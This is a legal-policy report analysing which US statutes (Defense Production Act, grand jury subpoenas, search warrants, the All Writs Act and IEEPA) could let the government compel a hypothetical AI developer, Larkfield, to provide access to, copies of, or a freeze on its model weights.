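Larkfield's 72-hour order cites no statute, so officials would have to replace it with one that invokes the DPA. If the Pentagon sent a rated order for one copy of the weights, Larkfield would normally have 15 working days to accept or reject it, or ten if it carried the highest rating, although emergency-preparedness orders can set much shorter deadlines. Larkfield has sold the Pentagon a service and has never delivered its weights to anyone. It would reject the order, arguing that it does not supply weights and makes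 them only for its own use.

Commerce could then direct Larkfield to accept the order, and the two sides would need to agree on a price. Under the rules on rated orders, suppliers must treat the government like a comparable customer, but Larkfield has no other customer for its weights and no list price. It could reasonably ask for a very large sum, since the Pentagon would no longer need to buy Larkfield's service once it had the weights. Officials would say Larkfield was using the price to refuse the order.

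Larkfield would find it much harder to resist a rated order for more of the service it already sells. It would have to put defence work ahead of its customers in Europe and Asia. The Pentagon could also send Larkfield's cloud provider a rated order for computing capacity, which the provider already sells. That capacity would help the government run a copy of the model but not obtain one.

Under its regulation, Commerce may issue an allocation order only when rated orders cannot meet defence needs or would severely disrupt the civilian economy. Commerce could most easily justify reserving a share of the servers on which Larkfield runs its model, because serving capacity is limited and a chip serving one customer cannot serve the Pentagon at the same time. If the order took so much capacity that Larkfield had to drop its civilian customers, those customers would argue that Commerce was controlling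 a civilian market and needed the findings in subsection (b). The government might reply that subsection (b) mentions only materials and that Larkfield sells a service. That reply would be hard to reconcile with a second order treating the weights as a material.

Commerce could also try to allocate the weights entirely to defence and order Larkfield to give them to nobody else. The regulation permits this form of order, since an allocation order can require a company to refrain from an activity. The order would be easier to defend if the armed forces were using the model and wanted to keep it from rivals. If the government simply thought the model too dangerous to release, it would be withholding the weights from everyone, which is hard to describe as an allocation. It could at least argue that the order served national defence, because the Act's definition of that term includes homeland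 security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

An order that Larkfield give the Pentagon its weights and delete all its own copies would go further than any of these. It would transfer the company's main asset, end its business, and closely resemble the requisition power that Congress let lapse. The words "to such extent" could literally cover an entire supply, but they would be a weak basis for taking the thing that produces it. Weights would probably also fail the scarcity test.

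The Pentagon might also order Larkfield to retrain the model so that it stops refusing certain military tasks. Rozenshtein notes that the definition of services, which covers the development of a critical technology item, gives the government a textual argument, but he doubts that courts would accept it. The government would have a stronger legal basis than the FBI had in 2016, when it relied on a statute with no compulsion power of its own to try to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. But a judge might still be reluctant to make a company build something that conflicts with its own product.

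An order to retrain a model also raises a First Amendment problem that a rated order for computing time does not. If a developer's training choices are editorial choices, an order to reverse them may compel the developer to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic curation as protected expression, though several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

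A government with its own copy of the weights could retrain the model itself, which makes an order for a copy more attractive to officials than its legal basis would suggest.

| Demand | Rated order | Allocation order |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes, for a service the developer already sells; disputed if the government rejects its terms of use | Yes, by reserving capacity; subsection (b) may apply if civilian customers lose service |
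| Copy | Arguable, but the developer probably has the better case | Arguable, and less certain |
| Exclusive custody | No | Very unlikely |
| Freeze | No | Arguable, if it keeps the model for defence use |

### The expiry date and H.R. 7688

Most of the DPA, including Title I, will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap spending law, set this date by replacing "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in the DPA's expiry clause (Congressional Record, 2026). The House approved the Senate's version of the bill by 370 votes to 48 on 1 September, according to *President Trump Signs Continuing Resolution to Fund Government Through December 11* (2026), a notice from AACOM, an association of medical colleges. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) confirms that the president signed it the next day.

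Congress had not passed another stopgap by 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another stopgap appeared inevitable and that the White House had suggested it run until 31 March. A new spending law would renew the DPA only if Congress included a provision renewing it. The annual defence bill, which Congress used to renew the DPA in December 2025, was also unfinished when the law firm Akin wrote *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) in Thanksgiving week.

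Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, but let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). During a lapse, the president could not use Title I to make Larkfield accept a new order. A contract Larkfield had already accepted would probably remain binding, because the expiry clause preserves obligations made before the end date. The immunity in section 4557 does not expire. Commerce's regulation rests partly on section 18 of the Selective Service Act, so the Pentagon could still place some orders for the armed forces, within that section's narrower limits.

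The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7688, is a pending bill that would renew the expiring powers for longer, to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no companion bill in mid-August. H.R. 7688 will die if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

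The bill would delete the words "or appropriate" from section 4511(a), so the president would have to consider an order necessary for national defence. Courts rarely second-guess such a judgment, so the change might matter little in practice. The bill would also raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still small for a frontier developer.

The bill's other limits may be narrower than they appear. The Congressional Research Service says the president could invoke Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. But the bill puts that requirement in subsection (b), alongside the findings on control of the civilian market. Read literally, the bill would let the president send Larkfield a rated order without a declared emergency. The same subsection would limit control of a material's general civilian distribution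 to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

The bill would also let agencies waive or revise their regulations to speed up the procurement of critical technologies under Title I. If AI models count as a critical technology, Commerce could set aside the rule that lets a developer refuse an order for an item it does not supply, which is developers' clearest written protection. A court would still have to decide from the text of section 4511 whether the president can compel a company to supply something it has never sold, because the bill's amendments to Title I do not address that question.

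## Investigative demands and the All Writs Act

A government that cannot make a developer sell its weights may still be able to demand them as information or evidence. The DPA contains a separate power to investigate companies, grand juries can subpoena files, and judges can issue search warrants. Officials who use these powers do not have to agree on a price or show that the armed forces need the product. But their purpose must be to find something out, which limits what they can ask for and what they can do with it afterwards.

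### The DPA's information power

The DPA's information power, 50 U.S.C. § 4555, entitles the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports, make companies keep records, take sworn testimony and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". Wilful refusal carries the same maximum penalty as disobeying a rated order. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt.

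The information has to help the president enforce or administer the DPA. Since 2003 this has expressly included studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Regulations must also ensure that a competent official has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A developer that had let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its model could argue that the government already had adequate data.

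Officials may not publish or disclose information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, and those who do so wilfully can be imprisoned for up to a year. But the president can lift this protection without going to court by determining that secrecy would harm national defence. H.R. 7688, the pending DPA bill, would add a restriction on sensitive personal information, according to the Congressional Research Service. Language models can memorise personal details from their training data, so a developer might cite that restriction to resist a demand for weights.

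It is unclear whether the power would survive a lapse in the DPA. Section 4555 gives it to the president while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. Yet the Congressional Research Service does not list section 4555 among the provisions exempt from the expiry date of 11 December 2026. A company that received a demand during a lapse could argue that the section itself had expired. The government would reply that the two-year extension would then have almost no purpose.

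### Reports under Executive Order 14110

President Biden used this power in October 2023. In *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), he told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models. The companies had to describe their training plans and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also had to report who owned and possessed the model's weights and how the weights were protected against theft.

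Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also required owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second to report the clusters' location and total computing power. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

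The order did not call for any company to hand over its weights. The Department of Commerce said in 2024 that developers had reported their test results, training plans and computing clusters. In September that year, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would require quarterly reports. The bureau planned to add the rule to its regulations on surveys of the defence industrial base, which suggests that officials saw the reports as a kind of industrial survey.

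President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and Commerce had not finalised the rule by then. Rescinding the order ended the reporting programme but did not change section 4555, so a later president could require similar reports again.

A demand for the weights themselves would be much harder to defend. Ball and Frazier think Congress gave Title VII of the Defense Production Act a minor role. They think its information power exists to find weak points in supply chains that matter for war and similar emergencies. On their reading, even the 2023 reports stretched the Act.

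### Whether weights are a record

The government could argue that weights are numbers in a file, and that courts routinely treat electronic files as records. Tax law offers some support. In United States v. Norwest Corp. (1997), a federal appeals court upheld an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) summons for a tax-preparation program that a bank had used. The statute in that case covered "books, papers, records, or other data". The DPA does not mention "other data", but it mentions "property", and a weights file is property.

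Congress restricted such summonses the next year. Under 26 U.S.C. 7612, the IRS generally cannot demand the source code of tax software if it can reasonably check the tax return in some other way. When the IRS does get the code, it may use the code only to examine the taxpayer who filed that return, and it needs the owner's permission or a court order to remove the code from the owner's premises. Congress evidently recognised that a program can be both a record and a valuable product. Section 4555 has no comparable safeguards for software, so a developer would have to ask a judge to impose them.

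The U.S. Code lets a company keep its original records on site if it provides a certified true copy or agrees with the president on what they contain. This protects a firm that needs its ledgers at the office. The first option is useless for weights, because a true copy is what the government wants. Larkfield would prefer the second option and could offer a sworn statement of the facts officials needed.

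Such a statement could include the file's size, the location of every copy and the names of employees with access. It could also include a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, which officials could use to check whether a stolen copy was Larkfield's. Nobody could run the model with this information, but an official who had the weights could, whatever he had wanted to learn from them.

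The power to inspect property supports a demand for access better than a demand for a copy. Inspecting a model could reasonably include running tests on Larkfield's machines while its staff watched. If an inspector left with a working copy, Larkfield could argue that he had taken the property he was supposed to inspect.

### Grand jury subpoenas

Prosecutors can subpoena evidence for a federal grand jury investigation without first showing probable cause that anyone committed a crime. The Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allow subpoenas for "data, or other objects" as well as documents, so prosecutors would not need to argue that model weights are records.

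If a criminal used Larkfield's model to break into a hospital's network, investigators would mainly want his account details and the logs of his requests to the model. They might want the weights if they suspected that Larkfield had secretly trained the model for such attacks, or if the accused claimed that the model had acted without his instructions.

Larkfield would probably fail if it argued only that the weights were irrelevant. In United States v. R. Enterprises (1991), the Supreme Court held that such an objection succeeds only if there is no reasonable possibility that the material will help the investigation. But a judge can quash or narrow a subpoena if compliance would be "unreasonable or oppressive". Larkfield could offer to run the investigators' tests itself, or to let an expert examine the weights at its office on a computer with no network connection, as companies in lawsuits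 often do to protect source code. A judge would have good reason to accept either offer, because a leak could destroy most of the weights' value.

Prosecutors may not use a grand jury to obtain a product for the Pentagon. Rule 6(e) generally limits the use of grand jury material to enforcing criminal law, and in 1983 the Supreme Court refused to give the government's civil lawyers automatic access to such material. Under a national security exception, however, prosecutors can share material involving foreign intelligence or counterintelligence with defence and intelligence officials to help them do their jobs. If foreign spies had tried to steal Larkfield's weights, the government might rely on this exception to pass a subpoenaed copy to an intelligence agency. Larkfield would answer that the exception covers information about foreign threats and does not extend to a working model, which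 is a tool.

A subpoena has little of the effect of a freeze. Larkfield would have to preserve the version under investigation, and deleting it could be obstruction of justice, but the company could still sell access to the model or publish the weights.

No grand jury subpoena for a frontier developer's weights is publicly known. Grand juries work in secret, so such a subpoena could exist, although a company that receives one is usually free to disclose it.

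### Search warrants and what happens to the copy

Agents with a search warrant can take evidence without waiting for the company to hand it over. The company does not have to be a suspect, as the Supreme Court held in Zurcher v. Stanford Daily (1978). A judge must first find probable cause to believe that the evidence is in the place the agents want to search, and the warrant must describe what they may take. If the hospital attacker used only one version of the model, a warrant for all of Larkfield's weights would probably be too broad.

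The rules on warrants define property to include information. They let agents copy a storage device, examine it later, and keep a copy of electronic information. The owner can ask a court to return seized property, but getting a drive back would not help Larkfield much if the FBI still had the weights.

Courts have not settled how long the government may keep such copies. In United States v. Ganias, Army investigators copied an accountant's hard drives in 2003 and kept files that their warrant did not cover. More than two years later, agents obtained a second warrant and searched those files for evidence of tax evasion. Three appeals judges ruled in 2014 that keeping the files had violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In 2016 the full appeals court upheld the conviction because the agents had acted in good faith, without deciding whether keeping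 the files was constitutional. Larkfield would therefore be wise to ask at the start for a deletion date and a ban on other uses.

The government could gain permanent ownership of model weights through criminal forfeiture. If a court convicts a company of certain computer crimes, it can order the company to forfeit personal property used to commit them. This might include weights that Larkfield had deliberately used to break into other companies' systems. But prosecutors would have to convict Larkfield itself, and the Eighth Amendment forbids a forfeiture grossly disproportionate to the offence. The government could not use criminal forfeiture against a developer merely because its model was dangerous.

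### What the All Writs Act requires

Agents who cannot carry out a valid warrant without help can ask a judge for an order under the All Writs Act, which dates from 1789. The Act lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions" and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law".

To use the All Writs Act, the government first needs an existing case or proceeding. In Clinton v. Goldsmith (1999), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not enlarge a court's jurisdiction. A judge who has issued a search warrant can issue an order that helps agents carry it out, but the president's 72-hour demand to Larkfield is not a court proceeding, so a judge could not use the Act to enforce it.

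The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that when a statute specifically addresses an issue, courts must follow that statute and cannot use the All Writs Act to get around it.

If the Act does apply, courts turn to United States v. New York Telephone Co. (1977). The FBI was investigating an illegal gambling business and had a court order to install pen registers, devices that record the numbers a telephone dials. The telephone company refused to provide lines that would let agents install them without the suspects noticing. The Supreme Court upheld an order requiring it to help, by five votes to four. Lower courts have drawn three main factors from the decision:

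- how closely the company is connected to the matter under investigation
- whether the order would impose an unreasonable burden
- whether the government needs the company's help

All three favoured the FBI. The suspects were using the company's lines, and the company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. The company regularly used pen registers itself, the work was easy, and the government would pay for it. The Court also saw no conceivable way for the FBI to carry out the surveillance without the company's help.

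### The iPhone cases

The FBI relied on this decision after a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. Agents had one attacker's work iPhone. His employer, the county government, owned it and had consented to a search, but nobody knew the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone by writing software that disabled the erase function, removed the delays between passcode guesses and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. Apple estimated that this would take six to ten employees between two and four weeks, and asked the judge to cancel the order. The day before the hearing in March, the government said that an outside party had shown it another way to unlock the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data and asked the judge to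 withdraw the order, so no court ruled on Apple's objections to it.

On 29 February 2016, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused to order Apple to help agents get data from an older iPhone in a Brooklyn drug case, even though Apple could extract some data without writing new software. Prosecutors said Apple had complied with at least 70 such orders before.

Prosecutors had argued that a judge could order anything that Congress had not prohibited. Orenstein rejected this reading because Congress had considered the question and prosecutors were seeking "authority that Congress chose not to confer" (quoted in Rozenshtein). He also thought that Apple was too remote from the suspect's crime, that the burden was unreasonable and that prosecutors had not proved they needed Apple. The government appealed to a district judge but dropped the case in April, after someone supplied the passcode.

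The government had a reasonable case in San Bernardino. A court had already authorised the search, so the user's privacy was no longer a reason to refuse. Apple had designed the lock, and the phone would accept only software carrying Apple's digital signature. There was also precedent for ordering a company to do some programming, because in 1980 an appeals court upheld an order that made a telephone company program its switching equipment to trace calls. Congress's failure to pass a bill did not legally bar the order.

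Apple replied that the telephone company had provided something it already used, but Apple would have to create a tool to defeat its own security. Prosecutors offered to limit the software to one phone and let Apple keep it, but Apple expected many more requests once the software existed. Apple also argued that Congress had left no gap for the All Writs Act to fill. A 1994 law requires telephone companies to build systems that allow wiretaps, but it exempts information services and does not let the government dictate the design of equipment.

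Apple had the better argument about new software, because a power to fill gaps in procedure is a weak basis for making a company design a product, particularly when Congress has debated the issue. Orenstein's ruling does not bind other judges, and his refusal to order even an existing service is more open to dispute because that request looked more like the one in New York Telephone.

### Three requests to Larkfield

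Suppose the FBI has a valid warrant for the version of Larkfield's model used in the hospital attack. Agents have copied the encrypted file from the cloud company and ask the judge to order Larkfield to decrypt it.

This request would probably succeed. Larkfield owns the file, so it is more closely connected to the search than Apple was to searches of its customers' phones. It already has the key, would need only minutes to use it and may be the only company that can. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld an All Writs Act order requiring a suspect to decrypt his own devices. Larkfield could not invoke the right against self-incrimination, as an individual sometimes can, because companies do not have that right.

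Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, is a less favorable precedent for developers. In 2013 the FBI obtained a subpoena and then a warrant for its encryption keys to monitor one customer. The owner first supplied the keys on paper in tiny type, and a judge fined him $5,000 a day until he provided them in usable form. He did so and shut the service down. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014, mainly because he had not properly raised his main objections in the lower court, so it did not decide whether the government may demand a key that exposes everyone's data to investigate one person. Larkfield should offer to decrypt only the file in the warrant and withhold any key that also opens its other models.

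The FBI might instead ask the judge to make Larkfield hand over a copy. If a subpoena or warrant already covers the weights, the All Writs Act adds little beyond practical help. If neither does, the Act cannot supply the authority. For example, if a judge had quashed a subpoena for the weights as oppressive, the prosecutor could not use the Act to obtain them. The Act also would not help the Pentagon enforce a rated order, because a court hearing that dispute could already order whatever the DPA required.

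A request that Larkfield build a modified model would probably fail. Investigators might want a version that no longer refused dangerous requests, to find out what the attacker could have achieved. Larkfield would have to choose training data, assign engineers and computing power, and test a product it did not want to make. This is more than the FBI asked of Apple in the San Bernardino case, and it raises some of the same objections as forced retraining under Title I of the DPA. It is also doubtful that the FBI would need Larkfield's help, because anyone with the weights and enough expertise can modify the model.

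### Orders to the cloud company

Investigators may prefer to approach the cloud company, which has less at stake than Larkfield and already handles many legal demands. But the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on data held by service providers, generally stops such companies from voluntarily disclosing the contents of customers' communications. A court might apply this rule to files a customer uploads for storage, though it is less clear that weights are a communication. The Act makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Officials who thought a model posed such a danger could ask the cloud company to hand over the file voluntarily, but this exception would not let them force the company to do so.

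With a warrant, the government can compel the cloud company to disclose the weights, and under a 2018 law the company cannot refuse merely because the server is abroad. While it seeks a warrant, the government can ask the company to preserve a copy for 90 days, and can renew that request for another 90. Larkfield might not know about any of this, because a judge can forbid the company to tell its customer if doing so would jeopardise the investigation.

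Larkfield's objections would still apply, because serving an overbroad warrant on someone else does not narrow it, and Larkfield would still own the trade secrets. But it might be able to raise them only after the government had a copy. The cloud company could object first, and its contract may require it to notify Larkfield when the law allows. Under 2017 Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should seek a business's data from the business itself where practical, unless doing so would compromise the investigation.

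The cloud company has Larkfield's encrypted weights but not the key. If Larkfield had let the company manage its keys, one order might be enough to obtain readable weights. Otherwise, agents could ask a judge to order the company to copy the decrypted weights from the memory of the machines serving customers. Some chips encrypt data in memory to prevent this. On machines without that protection, copying may be possible, but engineers would have to work out how the model was spread across many chips and reassemble it. The cloud company could then argue, as Apple did, that the government was ordering it to build a tool to defeat the security it sells.

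## Emergency economic powers under IEEPA

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the legal basis for most US sanctions, lets the president tell Americans what they may and must do with certain property. It does not require an investigation, as a subpoena does, or a purchase, as a rated order does. But a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property, which is hard to show for weights that an American company made and owns.

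### Declaring the emergency

The president may use IEEPA only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy (*50 USC 1701*). The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and the president may use the powers only to deal with that threat.

Presidents often declare such emergencies. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, counted 69 emergencies that had invoked IEEPA by January 2024. Of these, 39 were still in force, including the first, which President Carter declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but many last nearly a decade. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, which the president can veto. The president must report to Congress immediately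 when he uses IEEPA, but he can act without waiting for a reply.

The President can also rely on an emergency that has already been declared. In August 2020, President Trump acted against the video app TikTok under an emergency he had declared in May 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*. That emergency concerned technology from suppliers controlled by foreign adversaries, so it would not cover Larkfield, an American company with no controlling foreign shareholder.

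Officials would do better to cite foreign hackers who use Larkfield's model, or foreign spies who want to steal it, than the risk that it would help criminals everywhere attack hospitals. Larkfield could answer that broader claim by saying that the danger came from an American data centre, not from abroad. Judges rarely question a president's finding that an emergency exists, but the order must deal with the threat he named. A ban on sending the weights abroad plainly responds to foreign espionage, but delivering a copy to the Pentagon leaves Larkfield's own copy as exposed as before.

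### Blocking and compelled transfer

Section 1702, the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, lets the president "regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" the acquisition, holding, use, transfer or export of property with a foreign interest. This report calls a ban on exports or transfers a freeze. The power to "direct and compel" a "transfer" seems to cover ordering a copy of the weights to be handed over, and the same power over "use" might cover access. However, the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the listed verbs do not authorise tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions*.

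Presidents mostly use IEEPA for blocking. The owner of a blocked bank account, for example, keeps title to the money but cannot move it without a licence from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Vesting transfers title to the government. An intermediate order can require whoever holds the property to send it somewhere else without changing who owns it.

The government's strongest precedent, Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981), upheld an order of that intermediate kind. Carter had blocked Iran's assets in November 1979, ten days after Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran. Dames & Moore claimed about $3.4 million for studying sites for an Iranian nuclear power plant and obtained court orders attaching the property of Iranian banks. In January 1981 Iran released the hostages under an agreement that sent such claims to an international tribunal. Carter cancelled the attachments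 and ordered American banks to transfer Iran's assets to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for return to Iran.

Dames & Moore argued that IEEPA allowed a president only to continue or lift a freeze. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because that reading would make the words "compel", "nullify" and "transfer" meaningless. It held that Congress had specifically authorised the orders, which put them in the first of Justice Jackson's categories, where a president has the most power. In a footnote, the Court accepted that IEEPA did not then let the president take title to the assets, but said he could still dispose of them permanently in other ways.

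*Dames & Moore* could help a Pentagon lawyer. Private American companies had to hand over property they held, and the president did not need a vesting power to compel them. The case would be close to decisive if Larkfield were storing a model that belonged to a foreign government.

Larkfield's own weights differ from the assets in Dames & Moore v. Regan, which were undisputedly Iran's. The Court therefore didn't have to decide how small a foreign interest can be for IEEPA to apply, or whether a foreigner's minor stake lets the president direct what an American owner does with the rest. The government was also returning the assets to Iran as part of a settlement, not keeping them for its own use. Justice Rehnquist, who wrote the opinion, said the Court was laying down no general guidelines.

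The Court also held that IEEPA did not authorise the president to suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran, because a claim for money is not a right in any particular property. It still upheld the suspension, mainly because Congress had long accepted presidents' settlements of such claims. It left open whether the government owed compensation for the suspended claims. It rejected compensation for the cancelled attachments because the company had obtained them under a licence that the government could revoke at any time, whereas Larkfield's title to its weights has never depended on a licence.

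### A foreign interest in the weights

The statute uses the phrase "any interest" without defining it. OFAC's regulations define it very broadly, including indirect interests of every kind. A federal appeals court also read the phrase broadly in Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill (2002), after the Treasury froze the assets of an Illinois charity while investigating suspected links to terrorism. The charity was an American corporation and legally owned the assets, but the court ruled that a foreigner's beneficial interest was enough, which could cover money the charity held for the benefit of people abroad.

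IEEPA's powers still have limits. The House committee that reported the IEEPA bill in 1977 listed powers it had deliberately left out, including power over purely domestic transactions. If the smallest foreign connection counted as an interest, almost no large company's business would be purely domestic.

The government's most obvious argument is that Larkfield's foreign investors, who own 15 per cent of its shares, have an indirect interest in the model because they would receive part of the proceeds if Larkfield sold it. In 1952 the Supreme Court allowed innocent shareholders of an enemy-tainted company to claim a proportionate interest in its seized assets, under the older law from which Congress copied IEEPA's wording. Larkfield would cite a 2003 decision in which the Court restated the ordinary rule that shareholders do not own a company's assets. It could add that nearly every listed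 company has some foreign shareholders, so the government's reading would let a president direct most of American industry.

The government can deal with a worrying shareholder more directly by blocking his shares and dividends, stopping him from voting, and forbidding Larkfield to show him technical information. An order to deliver the weights would not reduce his influence, and it would mostly burden the Americans who own the other 85 per cent.

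A customer in Germany has an interest in its contract with Larkfield and in the money it has paid, so the president could forbid Larkfield to serve that customer. But if Larkfield broke the contract, the customer could sue for damages without owning any part of the model, and *Dames & Moore* treats such a claim as separate from property. The government would have a stronger argument if the customer had paid for its own version of the model and held a licence to the resulting weights. That version would probably contain nearly everything the Pentagon wanted, so developers that sell customised weights abroad take a legal risk that those selling only a service avoid.

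Foreign employees usually have access to the weights but no rights in them, because their contracts assign what they create to the company. Employees with shares or options have the same weak claim to the company's assets as other shareholders. The president could still try to prohibit Larkfield from giving a foreign employee a copy to take home. The transfer would give the employee an interest in the file, and the statute expressly mentions acquisition and exportation. This argument would not support an order to send the weights to the Pentagon, because that transfer involves no foreign recipient.

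If a foreign spy stole the weights, the government could argue that possessing a copy gave him an interest in it, even though he didn't own it. Separate sections of the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter provide for sanctions against foreigners responsible for economic espionage in cyberspace and the theft of Americans' trade secrets. OFAC could block the spy's assets and forbid American cloud companies to run the stolen copy. But the spy would have no interest in the separate copy on Larkfield's servers. The government might argue that his interest extends to that copy because both contain the same trade secret, but it would then be using the theft to justify taking the victim's property.

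Ball and Frazier's doubts about IEEPA seem right for Larkfield, but they would be weaker for a developer that was controlled by a foreign company or had licensed its weights abroad.

A freeze is also easier to impose at short notice. Since 2001 the president has been able to block property during an investigation, so OFAC can act before it has established the facts. Blocking all of Larkfield's property would stop its bank and cloud provider from dealing with it unless OFAC issued a licence. Few companies would risk helping Larkfield, because the civil penalty for a violation is the greater of $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, and wilful violations can carry up to 20 years in prison. Officials might then offer Larkfield a licence to keep operating if it handed over a copy of the weights, and the company could run out of money before a court decided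 whether the block was lawful.

The Constitution also limits blocking. In Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury (2012), a federal appeals court held that OFAC should have obtained a warrant before freezing the assets of a charity in Oregon. The ruling binds courts only in the western states, but these include California, where several leading developers are headquartered.

IEEPA is weaker as a power to collect evidence. It lets the president demand reports and require companies to produce "books of account, records, contracts, letters, memoranda, or other papers". Unlike the DPA's information power, this list does not mention property. The House committee also said in 1977 the bill gave the president no power to seize records, which makes it harder to argue that he can use the provision to obtain a working model.

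### Vesting and the fighting with Iran

IEEPA's predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, still lets the government take title to foreign property during a declared war. The government used it in 1942 to seize nearly all the shares of General Aniline & Film, an American chemical company with German owners, and controlled the company until 1965. Congress left the power to take title out of IEEPA in 1977 and added a limited version after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

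That addition applies only when the United States is "engaged in armed hostilities" or when a foreign country or foreign nationals have attacked it. The president may then confiscate the property of any foreign person, organisation or country that he determines planned, authorised, aided or took part in the hostilities or attacks. Title passes to the agency or person he names, which can use or sell the property for the benefit of the United States.

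President George W. Bush used this power on 20 March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war. He determined that the United States and Iraq were engaged in armed hostilities and vested blocked Iraqi government funds in the Treasury, including accounts of the central bank and the state oil-marketing organisation. He exempted diplomatic funds and money that creditors with court judgments had already attached, and said he intended to use the rest to help the Iraqi people and rebuild Iraq. All the property he confiscated had belonged to the Iraqi state.

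After Russia invaded Ukraine, Congress passed a separate law in 2024 to authorize the confiscation of Russian state assets. IEEPA's vesting clause was a poor fit because American forces were not fighting Russia.

The 2026 hostilities with Iran could meet the first condition, at least while fighting continues. The U.S. Code also makes it policy to seek to seize a country's foreign financial assets once US forces engage in hostilities against it. But a US-owned developer is not a foreign person and its weights are not Iran's property, so the president could not vest them merely because the United States was fighting Iran or an Iranian hacker had used the model.

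Suppose an Iranian agency that took part in the fighting had bought some of Larkfield's shares through a front company. The president could vest those shares in the Treasury, which would become a minority shareholder with no right to take possession of the weights. If the agency had instead stolen the weights and stored them on a computer in the United States, the president could confiscate the computer. The government would then have a working copy, but Larkfield would still own the trade secret and could demand that officials delete the file.

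### The exemption for informational materials

A freeze on exports faces a different obstacle, the Berman Amendment. Congress passed it in 1988 to bar presidents from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of publications, films and other informational materials. In 1994 Congress widened it to cover any information, commercial or not, "regardless of format or medium of transmission", and added compact discs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news feeds to its list of examples.

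Two courts applied the exemption to TikTok in 2020. On 24 September the Commerce Department published a list of five kinds of banned transactions with the company, starting with the app's distribution through American app stores. Three days later, Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia halted the app-store ban, hours before it was due to take effect. The Justice Department had argued that the ban covered only dealings between businesses. According to Treasury & Risk's *In 11th Hour, Why a DC Judge Sided With TikTok Against Trump* (2020), Nichols replied that the department was ignoring the statute's wording, because the purpose and effect of the ban were to reduce the number of American users to zero.

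On 30 October, in *Marland v. Trump*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ruled for three TikTok creators. She relied on the effect of the restrictions, which would have stopped people from exchanging videos on the app, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL 2021). On 7 December Nichols blocked the remaining restrictions. He considered the government's aims and found that they included stopping data from reaching China and propaganda from entering the United States. He also refused to read an exception for cyber-espionage into the exemption, according to Hogan Lovells' *Court rulings reinforce limitations on sweeping executive orders based on IEEPA*.

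These were preliminary rulings by trial judges, so they do not bind other courts. The government appealed, but President Biden revoked the TikTok order in 2021 before an appeals court decided the question.

Larkfield could argue that weights are information in a digital format. The statute's examples are not exhaustive, and by 1994 people commonly bought software on CD-ROMs. Developers and researchers also publish weights for others to study. If the government said it was regulating only Larkfield's dealings with a hosting company, Larkfield could cite both judges' reliance on the word "indirectly".

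The government would reply that everything on the exemption's list carries something for people to read, watch or hear, whereas model weights are numbers that nobody reads. It would add that its aim is to stop a tool from spreading, not to stop people abroad from learning its contents. OFAC has long taken a similar view of software. Its Iran regulations, for instance, do not apply the exemption to software subject to US export controls, or to works that do not yet fully exist when the parties make their deal.

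The exemption also does not protect exports that the government controls under two older export-law provisions, or acts that the espionage laws prohibit. Congress repealed those two provisions in 2018 when it passed a new export-control law. It is unclear whether controls under the new law count in their place, so Larkfield could claim that the export-control exception no longer applies to its weights.

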